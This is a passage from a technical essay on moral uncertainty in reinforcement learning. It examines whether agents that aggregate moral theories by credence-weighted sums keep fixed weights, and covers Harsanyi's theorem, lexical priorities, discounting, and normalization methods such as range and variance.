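$$U = c_0 + \sum_i c_i\,u_i.$$

The converse is also true: a decision-maker with any such weights satisfies the premises about its own ranking.

To see why the theorem holds, let $d$ be the list of changes in probability when one lottery replaces another. The entries of $d$ add up to zero. The new lottery is at least as good as the old one on theory $i$ if $\sum_a d(a)u_i(a) \ge 0$, where the sum is over outcomes $a$. By the Pareto condition, if this inequality holds for every theory, it also holds with $U$ in place of $u_i$. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, $U$ must then be a sum of the $u_i$ with nonnegative weights, plus a constant.

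The linearity of the weighting depends mainly on the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$. Independence requires that it also prefer a 50% chance of $L$ to a 50% chance of $M$ when the other 50% is the same in both cases, and likewise for every other positive probability. This makes $U$ an expected value, so the proof can treat the change from one lottery to another as a sum. Without independence, the Pareto condition would still rule out dominated choices, but the agent could combine the theories' expected values nonlinearly. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) compares Harsanyi's theorem with a related family of theorems originating with the economist Gérard Debreu. After some adjustments, the only difference is that Debreu's version contains an arbitrary increasing function, which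 Harsanyi's premises force to be linear.

The theorem allows rules other than maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Hänni and Popper note that an agent that always follows its favourite theory also fits the theorem, with a weight of one on that theory and zero on the rest. Ruling out zero weights requires a stricter Pareto condition, under which the decision-maker must strictly prefer an option that is better on one theory and no worse on any other.

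Harsanyi's theorem can fail for learning agents because the number of possible histories may be infinite and the agent's policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points this out and proves a version that holds for reinforcement learning. That version implies that no single reward can express an objective if the objective's formula isn't an increasing function of a weighted sum. Whether a single reward is enough can depend on the environment. Maximizing the lowest of several returns is normally nonlinear, but if one reward function gives the lowest return under every policy, the rule just maximizes that reward.

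All three premises are open to objection. Some moral theories may only rank options, without any fact about how much better one is than another, and so have no $u_i$. Hänni and Popper reply that one can adapt the expected-choiceworthiness rule to handle such theories somewhat better, but they grant that the difficulty remains and also affects their own argument. The theorem then applies only to theories that rank lotteries in the required way, and an agent with some credence in other theories needs a further rule for them.

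The objection to independence appeals to fairness. Suppose option A is worth 1 on the first of two theories and 0 on the second, option B is the reverse, and the agent finds A and B equally good. It may still prefer to toss a coin, because the toss gives each theory a chance. Independence forbids this preference, since a lottery between two equally good options can't be better than either. A defender of independence can ask what the agent does once the coin has landed on A. If a toss is better than A, the agent should toss again, and it will never act. If it stops because a fair toss has already taken place, then "A after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "A without one", and the agent's preferences satisfy independence once the outcomes are described to include the toss. But a defender who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any behaviour consistent with independence, so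 this reply is convincing only if a moral theory really does assign value to the toss.

The Pareto condition is hard to defend when everyone agrees for incompatible reasons. Adherents of one moral outlook might favour a subsidy because they think a larger population is better and predict that the subsidy will raise the birth rate. Adherents of another might favour it because they think a smaller population is better and predict that the birth rate will fall. Yet on any single estimate of the subsidy's effect, at least one group has no reason to favour it. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), economists have proposed weaker forms of the Pareto condition because of such spurious unanimity. One reply is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, which rule out such cases. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires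 Non-Markovian Rewards* states this assumption and notes that the theorem fails if each party uses its own subjective probabilities. The reply protects the Pareto condition by limiting the theorem to moral theories combined with the same factual predictions. If the predictions differ, the weights may have to change.

### The risk of triviality

The theorem gives some fixed weights $c_i$ but doesn't connect them to credences. Since only the product of credence and scale affects choices, Hänni and Popper can make the connection afterwards by multiplying each theory's scores by $c_i/C_i$, where $C_i$ is the agent's credence in that theory. The agent then counts as maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

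Consider an agent that has 60% credence in utilitarianism but does nothing when ten people are on the track. If it averaged the given scores by credence, it would switch. But its behaviour fits weights of 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.9 for deontology, which result from dividing the utilitarian scores by 6 and multiplying the deontological ones by 2.25. With those scales, the agent is following the expected-choiceworthiness rule. Alternatively, one can keep the original scales and say that its real credence in utilitarianism is 10%.

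If either the credences or the scales can be chosen freely, calling an agent a maximizer of expected choiceworthiness adds almost nothing to saying that its choices fit some fixed weighting. (A theory with zero weight is an exception when only the scales are free, because multiplying its scores by zero would erase its ranking of the options.) If new scales can also be chosen for each problem, any Pareto-optimal choice by an agent that can randomize would count as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, and the strong reading would be equivalent to the weak one.

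The claim can be fully tested only if something other than the agent's choices fixes the credences and the scales. One can then calculate what the agent should do and check whether it does that. Part of the strong reading can be tested without knowing the credences and scales, because their products must stay the same from one decision to the next. This is what Hänni and Popper mean when they require an agent's decisions to "hang together".

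### Looking for conflicting weights

One can test whether a fixed linear weighting explains a rule by taking two decisions and finding, for each, the set of weightings under which the rule's choice would be optimal. If no weighting is in both sets, no fixed linear weighting explains the rule. With two theories, each set is a range of values of $w$, so the test is whether the two ranges overlap.

An agent might obey deontology when few lives are at stake and utilitarianism when many are. With three people on the track, it does nothing, which is optimal only if $w$ is at most 1/2. With a hundred people on the track, it pushes the large man, which is optimal only if $w$ is at least 3/4. Each choice maximizes some weighted sum, so the agent satisfies the weak reading, but no single value of $w$ makes both choices optimal.

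The agent's two conflicting choices together harm four people and have a total deontological score of −4. Switching both times would also have harmed four people, but with a total deontological score of −2. Switching twice therefore dominates what the agent did, even though each of its choices was Pareto-optimal on its own. If the agent had chosen a single Pareto-optimal plan for both decisions, with lotteries allowed, both choices would have had to fit one set of positive weights. A rule that conflicts with itself when it treats each decision as a separate problem may therefore be consistent when it treats them as one problem, although its weights may still depend on which decisions the plan covers.

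Some decisions constrain $w$ more than others. Switching when there are ten people on the track shows only that $w$ is between 1/9 and 3/4. Choosing a lottery between switching and doing nothing in the same case would show that $w$ is exactly 1/9, and choosing it with 101 people on the track would show that $w$ is exactly 1/100. An agent that chose the lottery both times would therefore fail the test. Hänni and Popper use such a pair of lotteries to show that Nash bargaining fails.

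The comparison is fair only if the agent has the same credences and scales in both decisions and has received no new moral evidence between them. It must also exclude the weighting that gives every theory zero, which makes the agent indifferent between all options and so fits any behaviour without explaining it.

With three or more theories, checking decisions in pairs may not show whether one weighting fits them all. Suppose an agent gives up 1.1 units on theory 2 to gain one on theory 1, 1.1 on theory 3 to gain one on theory 2, and 1.1 on theory 1 to gain one on theory 3. Any two of these choices fit a common weighting, but all three together would require the weight on theory 1 to be at least 1.331 times itself, which is possible only if every weight is zero. By Eduard Helly's theorem, if every group of as many decisions as there are theories has a common weighting, so does any finite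 collection of decisions.

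## Theories that cannot be written as rewards added over time

An agent's choices can fit a single weighting on every finite list of decisions but fit no weighting on all decisions. Suppose an agent always puts deontology first and uses utilitarianism only to break ties. In the trolley case it does nothing, however many people are on the main track. For $X$ above 7/3, doing nothing is optimal only if the weight on utilitarianism is at most $1/(X-1)$. On any finite list of trolley cases, a weight small enough for the largest $X$ also works for the others, but no positive weight is small enough for every $X$. A weight of zero also fails, because it leaves ties unbroken. If shouting a warning would save five people and break no rule, this agent shouts, whereas an agent with zero weight on utilitarianism is indifferent.

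### Absolute priority

This kind of priority is called lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. It can also occur inside a single theory, which then violates the proof's first premise, that choiceworthiness is a reward added up over time. Take a theory that forbids killing absolutely and otherwise favours saving as many people as possible. No finite penalty for killing can express this, since saving enough lives would outweigh it. An infinite penalty can't be outweighed, but it remains infinite when multiplied by any positive credence. An agent with 0.1% credence in the theory would then obey it whenever one option involved killing and another didn't. If there are only two options and a different theory puts an infinite penalty on each, both have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity and the rule can't rank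 them.

A defender of weights can reply that the number of people is limited. If at most ten billion lives are ever at stake, a weight on utilitarianism below one in ten billion makes the agent do nothing in every trolley case. Such a weight reproduces the agent's choice among the three acts but not its ranking of lotteries, even with ten people on the track. An example is the ranking of a 10% chance of pushing against a 41% chance of switching, where the agent otherwise does nothing.

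| Lottery | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of pushing | −9.1 | −0.40 |
| 41% chance of switching | −6.72 | −0.41 |

An agent that puts deontology first prefers the chance of pushing. A weighted sum favours the chance of switching once the weight on utilitarianism exceeds about 0.004. As the chance of switching falls towards 40%, the difference on deontology and the weight above which the sum gives the wrong ranking both approach zero. No positive weight on utilitarianism therefore ranks all the lotteries as this agent does.

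*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, in general, no single reward ranks all policies as lexical priority does. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when two theories always rank policies in exactly opposite ways. The ranking of policies below the best one matters because a learning program often can't find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to correctly rank the policies the program does find.

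### A large enough ethical weight

Designers who need only the best policy in one known environment can still use a weighted sum. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that calculates how much weight the moral reward needs for an agent to respect a moral value first and pursue its own task second.

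In the example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. Its own reward is −1 per step and 20 for arriving. The moral reward is −1 for throwing the garbage at another pedestrian and 1 for taking it to a bin. If the agent's own reward has a weight of one, three policies are each optimal for some weight on the moral reward.

| Policy | Own task | Moral value | Optimal moral weights |
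|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Obey only the ban on hitting people | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 7 and above |

The algorithm compares the two policies with the highest moral value. Using the bin is better than merely obeying the ban when

$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e,$$

which means that the moral weight $w_e$ must exceed 7. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent with a weight of 7.1, it learned to use the bin.

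They prove that such a weight exists for every finite environment in which the agent can avoid breaking any norm and still earn the maximum reward for praiseworthy acts. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. Each less ethical policy has a finite advantage on the agent's own task and a positive shortfall on the moral reward, so the weight only needs to exceed the largest ratio of advantage to shortfall.

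The guarantee holds for the environment the designer gave the algorithm. In the trolley case, with a weight of one on utilitarianism, deontology needs a weight above $X-2$ to make the agent do nothing. This threshold is 8 for ten people and 99 for 101, so a designer who calculated the weight for ten people would have to recalculate it for 101. The guarantee also excludes dilemmas in which every option breaks a norm, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set aside. In those dilemmas, an agent that follows lexical priority can still choose the option that deontology ranks as least bad.

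### Learning priorities directly

Another approach is to train the agent on the priorities themselves, without weights. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aim for a policy that passes a series of filters. The first filter keeps the policies whose return on the most important objective is within a tolerance $\epsilon_1$ of the best possible. The next keeps those whose return on the second objective is close to the best among the remaining policies, and so on. The tolerances can be zero, but estimated returns almost never tie exactly, so the less important objectives would then hardly ever affect which policy is chosen.

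A positive tolerance makes the conflict with fixed weights easier to detect. Suppose the tolerance on deontology is 0.1 and the agent may use lotteries. Whether there are ten or 101 people on the track, the best remaining policy for utilitarianism is to switch with probability 10% and otherwise do nothing. No single weight makes that lottery optimal in both cases, so two decisions are enough to rule out a fixed weighting.

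Priorities are harder to learn than a single reward. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few earlier methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. The equation calculates a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of the next state, which lets an ordinary agent plan one step at a time. With a tolerance, what the agent may do now can depend on how much of the tolerance it will use later. The paper also reports that some earlier methods could fail to reach the goal. It proposes a new algorithm, but claims only that the algorithm has the potential to solve these problems.

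A benchmark built for ranked norms may still use a weighted sum to score agents. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 trolley-style problems in which a designer ranks the norms an agent should follow. In one problem, doing nothing kills five people, flipping a switch kills three and pushing a bystander kills one. A policy gets a score between 0 and 1 on each norm, and the benchmark adds the weighted scores and divides by the total weight. If the ban on personally harming someone ranks above minimizing deaths, the ban gets a weight of 200 and minimizing deaths a weight of 1. Before the division, flipping the switch scores 200.4, doing nothing 200 and pushing 0.8, which is the order that strict priority requires.

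The weight of 200 comes from a setting that treats differences of less than 0.01 on the higher norm as insignificant. For smaller differences, the weighted sum can disagree with strict priority. A policy that flips the switch 99.9% of the time and pushes 0.1% of the time scores about 200.2, more than doing nothing, even though doing nothing carries no risk of breaking the more important norm. A third norm at the top would need a weight of 20,200. The scores also have to stay between 0 and 1, so Rosen and colleagues divide the deaths in this problem by five. In a problem with a hundred people, the same method would divide deaths by a hundred, so each death would count a twentieth as much as it does here, even if the weight on the normalized score stayed fixed.

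### Theories that discount at different rates

Theories that are each ordinary rewards may not add up to a single reward if they discount the future differently. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to a patient theory with discount factor 0.99 and an impatient one with discount factor 0.9. Every year it can either plant trees, worth 1 on the patient theory, or feed people, worth 2 on the impatient theory. Each act is worth nothing on the other theory.

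Viewed from year 0, the relative weight of the patient theory grows by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 each year. The plan with the highest expected choiceworthiness is to feed people through year 7 and plant trees from year 8, when the cumulative factor first exceeds 2. A summed reward that depends only on the state and the action can't produce this plan, because the agent faces the same state every year, and an act that is strictly better in one year would be strictly better in all of them. An agent that recalculated the discounted values from scratch each year would feed people forever.

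*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* gives an example in which recalculating each day clearly leaves an agent worse off. Each day the agent can play for a reward of 0.5 or work for a reward of 0.3. Rewards from play have a daily discount factor of 0.5, and rewards from work have one of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then working 3.20, and playing for two days and then working 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But each day it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00.

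The paper proves that the problem is general, using Harsanyi's theorem and a requirement called dynamic consistency: the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match its preferences tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's value for a plan is a sum of the theories' values with weights $w_i$. Theory $i$ multiplies the value of whatever follows the first step by $\gamma_i$, and the agent multiplies it by its own factor $\gamma$. If the weights stay the same from one step to the next, then matching the part of the sum that comes from each theory gives

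$$w_i\gamma_i = w_i\gamma.$$

With fixed weights, every theory with a nonzero weight must therefore have the same discount factor as the agent. If the discount factors differ, each theory's weight has to change at each step in proportion to its discount factor. In the example, after one day the weight on play becomes 0.5 and the weight on work becomes 0.9. Playing a second day and then working is now worth 2.68, compared with 2.70 for working from then on, so the agent keeps to its plan.

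To apply the changing weights, the agent needs to remember only one extra number per theory, or just the time if the discount factors are constant. The weights on the theories' original rewards depend on time. One could call the weighting fixed by moving the changing factor into the rewards, so that planting trees counts for more each year relative to feeding people, but this only describes the same calculation differently.

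Keeping to the original plan also means that after 100 years the patient theory has about 14,000 times its initial relative weight, even though the agent has learned nothing in its favour. The paper suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually returns to its initial weights, which makes it somewhat less consistent. It also raises the possibility of an objectively correct discount factor, which would remove the conflict if every theory had to use it. For moral theories this can beg the question, because a morally uncertain agent may be uncertain how much the future matters. Unlike a fixed weighting of the theories' rewards, the expected-choiceworthiness rule can represent that uncertainty, by averaging the theories' values at the start.

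### Theories that depend on the past

Many moral judgments depend on what happened before the current state. Whether an agent should meet Ann at noon may depend on whether it promised to, and whether it should give Ben the next treatment may depend on how much treatment he has already had. But if two different pasts lead to the same state, an act gets the same reward after either one.

The remedy is to add the relevant facts to the state. Tracking one promise takes a single yes-or-no entry, but tracking 20 possible promises, each either made or not, can turn every original state into just over a million states.

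To be fair over time, a policy has to keep track of what each person has already received. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes a truck that serves two clients, where a day's work is valued by the number of deliveries to the client who received fewer. A deterministic policy that ignores the past always serves the same client, so its value is zero. Choosing one client by a coin toss each morning is fair on average, but one client still gets nothing each day. A policy that remembers past deliveries can alternate between the two clients.

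An ordinary reward can produce this behaviour if the state includes the difference between the two clients' totals. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it serves the client who is behind, and without discounting, these rewards add up to the smaller total. With 100 deliveries a day, the difference has 201 possible values, which is a modest addition to the state.

The same idea works for any theory that scores each complete history and evaluates a policy by its expected score, as long as the process ends after a fixed number of steps. The designer makes the whole history part of the state and gives the score as a reward at the end. The five-line proof then applies, with the original credences as fixed weights. But the number of states can become enormous. A process with 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible histories, and a simple learning program would have to learn about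 each one separately.

Without the extra memory, some theories cannot be expressed by any reward. Suppose a theory values a life by its total well-being, but with diminishing returns, so that an extra good year matters less to someone who has already had many. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that no reward on the original states can match this valuation for every possible sequence of states and actions, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. The paper notes an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. Storing the whole history in the state turns any process of fixed length into such a tree.

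Some theories depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. For example, failing to rescue someone may be wrong only if a rescue was possible. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, for any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as such a theory does. In the trolley case, a designer could penalize doing nothing where the switch works and omit the penalty where the switch is jammed. But no single reward matches the theory's rankings in every environment, unless the theory's dependence on possibilities makes no difference to those rankings. Writing a suitable reward requires detailed knowledge of what is possible, and a learning agent is often put into an environment because nobody has that knowledge.

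Extra memory doesn't help to write a theory as rewards added over time if the theory's score for a policy isn't an average over histories. For example, a theory might rank tossing a fair coin to decide between two equally good options above choosing either one directly. Memory can help if the theory values the toss itself, because the history can record that the toss took place.

### Theories with different structures

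An agent may have some credence in a theory that scores options numerically, some in one with absolute prohibitions, and some in one that only ranks options. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) describes a similar variety in machine ethics. Programmers usually represent duties as constraints and good consequences as rewards, while the paper proposes representing virtues as stable dispositions.

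One method they discuss gives the agent a model policy to stay close to. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the model's. Suppose that lying earns 1, honesty earns 0 and the model policy is honest 80% of the time. An agent that is honest with probability $p$ then maximizes

$$(1-p) - \lambda(p-0.8)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the best value of $p$ is 0.7. The agent strictly prefers this lottery to both honesty and lying, which is impossible under any weighted sum of rewards. This is also a strange account of virtue, since few people would call someone honest for telling the truth exactly 70% of the time.

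Ethical theories differ in structure, which is a problem for any single aggregation rule because such a rule needs the same kind of information from every theory. One option is to assign numbers to the theories that lack them. But a large finite penalty for killing implies that saving enough lives would justify it, which contradicts an absolute prohibition. Another option is to use only the information that all the theories provide, such as their rankings, but this ignores how much is at stake. Utilitarianism ranks pushing above switching and switching above doing nothing whether ten people are at risk or 101, so an agent that knew only the rankings would have to act the same way in both cases.

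Another response is to drop numbers altogether. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a delivery robot has a duty not to push people off a narrow bridge and a duty to rescue anyone who falls into the water. It learns from feedback which duty takes priority when it can't fulfil both. The thesis argues that rewards tend to favour a consequentialist view of ethics. They don't have to, since the deontological score in the trolley case penalizes acts and not just outcomes, but they can't make one duty always override another, however high the stakes. A priority order can, but by itself it can't represent credences, such as the robot being only 60% confident that rescue comes first.

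The most direct way to handle structurally different theories is to combine them in stages. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a design in which a filter removes actions that break non-negotiable rules, and another component then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian policy based on context. They present it as a conceptual framework and haven't tested it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest first using the expected-choiceworthiness rule to combine all the theories that share a scale into one "virtual" theory, and only then dealing with the theories that can't be compared. The virtual theory would still use a fixed linear weighting, but the second-stage rule would determine whether the agent's final choices fit any fixed weighting.

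## Putting theories on a common scale, and whether the weights then stay fixed

Before an agent can average theories' scores by credence, it needs to know how much a unit on one theory is worth on another. Ecoffet and Lehman tested how much this matters in the classic trolley problem, with $X$ people on the main track and one on the side track. Switching scores −1 on both utilitarianism and deontology, while doing nothing scores $-X$ on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology. They then replaced deontology with a "boosted" version that scores switching at −10. This is the same theory in smaller units, but it changes when the agent switches. With ten people on the main track, an agent that adds credence-weighted scores switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 1/10 on the original scores, but on the boosted scores its credence must be above 10/19, or about 53%.

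One way to choose the units is to find a judgment that two theories share and give it the same value on both. Tarsney argues that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to support precise comparisons. But the method doesn't work for every pair. MacAskill and colleagues consider utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Both theories hold that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so one could set the units by treating saving one woman as equally valuable on both. Utilitarianism values saving one at 9 whatever her age. Prioritarianism values it at √25 − √16 = 1 if the women are 16, and at √73 − √64, or about 0.54, if they are 64. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian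 units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

Even when theories are compared consistently, one theory can determine almost every choice. If the stakes are set equal under total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant, they are vastly higher under total utilitarianism in a world with billions. An agent would then follow total utilitarianism in nearly every decision about population, even if it had most of its credence in average utilitarianism.

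### Dividing by the spread

Statistical normalization avoids the search for shared judgments by using only the pattern of each theory's own scores. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several such methods. Each divides a theory's scores by some measure $S_i$ of their spread over a set $M$ of $n$ options. If $m_i$ is theory $i$'s average score over the set, three of the measures are

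$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{range:}\quad & S_i = \max_{A\in M} CW_i(A) - \min_{A\in M} CW_i(A)\\
\text{variance:}\quad & S_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{A\in M}\big(CW_i(A)-m_i\big)^2}\\
\text{fixed sum:}\quad & S_i = \sum_{A\in M}\big(CW_i(A)-\min_{B\in M} CW_i(B)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule, which gives every theory's best option the same score and every theory's worst option the same score. The economist Amartya Sen mentioned the fixed-sum rule, which sets each theory's worst option at zero and makes its scores add up to one, to show that the range rule wasn't the only symmetrical choice. Variance normalization divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If a theory scores all options equally, its spread is zero and the methods leave its scores unchanged, since it can't affect the choice.

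After normalization, the agent maximizes $\sum_i (C_i/S_i)\,CW_i(A)$. Theory $i$'s share of the total weight is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{C_i/S_i}{\sum_j C_j/S_j}.$$

In the three-option trolley case with ten people on the main track and equal credences, the three methods give nearly the same result.

| Method | Utilitarian spread | Deontological spread | Utilitarian share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
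| Range | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Variance | 4.03 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| Fixed sum | 17 | 7 | 0.29 |

All three shares lie between 1/9 and 3/4, so the agent switches. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten no longer matters, because their spread grows by the same factor. But the weights no longer equal the credences. Utilitarianism has half the credence but less than a third of the weight, because its scores vary more.

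### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by a principle of equal say, which requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. Two mirror-image theories show how the methods differ. On the first, nearly all options are about equally good and a few are terrible. On the second, nearly all are about equally bad and a few are wonderful. The fixed-sum rule gives the second theory more influence, because its average is close to its minimum. As another alternative to Lockhart's rule, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned using the distance from the average to the maximum, which favors the first theory. Methods based on range or variance give the two theories equal influence.

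Range normalization has trouble with theories that sort options into two groups. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes lying as bad under the ban as going from the best outcome to the worst is under utilitarianism, so it requires her to tell the truth, and would do so even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

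Variance normalization reduces this effect. For example, suppose one theory scores half of 100 options at 0 and half at 1, while another scores one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so after normalization the second theory's range is about seven times that of the first.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. One starts from a theory that scores all options equally and so has no influence. If there are $n$ options, each theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the theories without influence form a line through that space. A theory's influence is its distance from the line. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the theory's average score, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation. (The article leaves out the factor $\sqrt{n}$,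 which is the same for every theory.) Equal distances therefore mean equal variances. But the conclusion depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate, the same argument supports the range rule, and if distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports normalizing the average distance from the median.

The other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody knows how an agent's credence will be divided, and one theory gets a tiny amount more. If that theory scores option A above option B by $d$, the chance that the extra credence changes the choice from B to A is proportional to $d$. The change is also an improvement of $d$ according to that theory, so the expected improvement is proportional to $d^2$. The average of $d^2$ over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so theories with equal variance gain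 equally from extra credence. Counting only the chance of changing the choice would mean normalizing the average of $d$ instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the improvement, since for utilitarianism a decision about a pinprick matters less than one about a million lives.

Sepielli objects that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if a decision has low stakes on a theory, the agent should represent them as low. MacAskill and colleagues largely accept this where two theories are comparable, and normalize by variance only where there is no fact about how the theories' units compare. The objection then has less force, because there is no true comparison for the normalization to misrepresent. But the principle also loses some of its authority, because it has become a convention for reaching a decision. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose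 author worked with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill to find a principled normalization, concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Variance is therefore a reasonable default under assumptions that a critic can reject without inconsistency. The choice among these measures matters less to the claim about fixed weights than the choice of the set $M$.

### One set of options or a new one each time

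If the agent calculates the spreads once, over a fixed set of options, each $S_i$ is a constant. The proof's third premise holds, and the agent maximizes the single reward

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{S_i}\,W_i(s,a,s').$$

If the agent instead calculates the spreads over the available options, $S_i$ and the weights depend on the choice set, so the strong reading of the claim fails. The weights are always positive, so the agent still chooses a supported option in each problem and the weak reading holds.

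For example, the trolley case with ten people could have a fourth option that causes a disaster, scoring −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Both theories rank this option last. Adding it raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from about 4 to 128, but raises that of the deontological scores only from 1.7 to 3.9.

| Method | Utilitarian share, three options | Utilitarian share with the disaster added | Choice |
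|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.31 | 0.03 | Switch, then do nothing |
| Variance | 0.30 | 0.03 | Switch, then do nothing |
| Fixed sum | 0.29 | 0.03 | Switch, then do nothing |

Adding an option that the agent would never take has changed its choice between two others, so ten people are harmed instead of two. An agent with fixed weights that strictly prefers switching to doing nothing keeps that preference whatever other options become available.

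Both choices are optimal at a weight of exactly 1/9, where switching and doing nothing tie. But no fixed weight makes both optimal if there are 12 people on the track when the disaster is available. The utilitarian share is still about 0.03, so the agent does nothing, which is optimal only for weights up to 1/11, while switching in the original case requires a weight of at least 1/9.

With only two options, normalizing over the choice set removes all information about the size of the stakes. Every such method makes the gap between the better and worse option the same size for all theories, so the agent chooses the option favored by theories with more total credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this to prove that any such method can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options are offered in pairs. In their example, the agent has credence 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each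 of S and T.

| Option | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When offered two options at a time, the agent picks B over A and C over B, in each case because theories with a total credence of 0.7 rank the chosen option higher. It also picks A over C, with a total credence of 0.6. No fixed weighting can produce this pattern, because the weighted sum would have to increase from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If the agent instead normalizes once over all three options, the theories have equal spreads, the averages for A, B and C are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the agent ranks C above B above A in every choice.

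### The dispute over which set to use

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad approach, which calculates the spreads across all the decisions an agent might face. It avoids circular preferences, and it allows a decision to have high stakes on one theory and low stakes on another, as a choice about lying may have for Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. *Moral Uncertainty*, two of whose three authors also co-wrote the article, tentatively prefers the narrow approach, which normalizes over the available options. Its main practical reason is that people can roughly survey those options but have no idea where one of them ranks among all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues grant that under the narrow approach, removing an unchosen option can change the choice, and they doubt that an agent with circular preferences is open to exploitation.

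Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) shows that the narrow approach can lead to a plan that is worse on every theory. An agent divides its credence equally between two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise its credence in one of them, say to 0.6. If the argument favors theory 1, the agent will choose between a bold option, worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If the argument favors theory 2, the choice will be the same except that the bold option will be worth 1 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2.

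Each choice has two options, so narrow normalization treats a one-point gap on the favored theory as equal to a three-point gap on the other. The agent therefore takes the bold option both times. If theory 1 is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, so always taking the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on theory 2. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both.

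The agent's changing credences don't cause the trouble in this example. If the agent keeps the two theories on any fixed scale and updates its credences properly, its choices maximize one weighted sum of the plan's initial values. A plan that is worse than another available plan on both theories can't maximize such a sum.

The broad approach has difficulties of its own. Gustafsson observes that on total utilitarianism there is no best possible option, since one can always add more happiness, and that the variance over all possible options is undefined. To deal with this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by how probable the agent would have thought it before having any evidence. A theory without upper or lower limits can then have a finite variance if extreme options are improbable enough. But the variance is still infinite if, for example, the probability of facing an option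 worth at least $n$ lives falls in proportion to $1/n^2$.

These prior probabilities also help with the problem of counting options. In an example by MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. If the agent counts one option as two, perhaps because it could flick a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, although nothing of moral interest has changed. If each option has a size and the two versions divide the original's size between them, the variances stay equal. Gustafsson replies that this helps only when an existing option is split. If a new option becomes available that scores the same as an old one on every theory, the total size grows, and narrow normalization can still change the choice. He also finds it implausible that what an agent should do today depends on probabilities it assigned before it knew anything.

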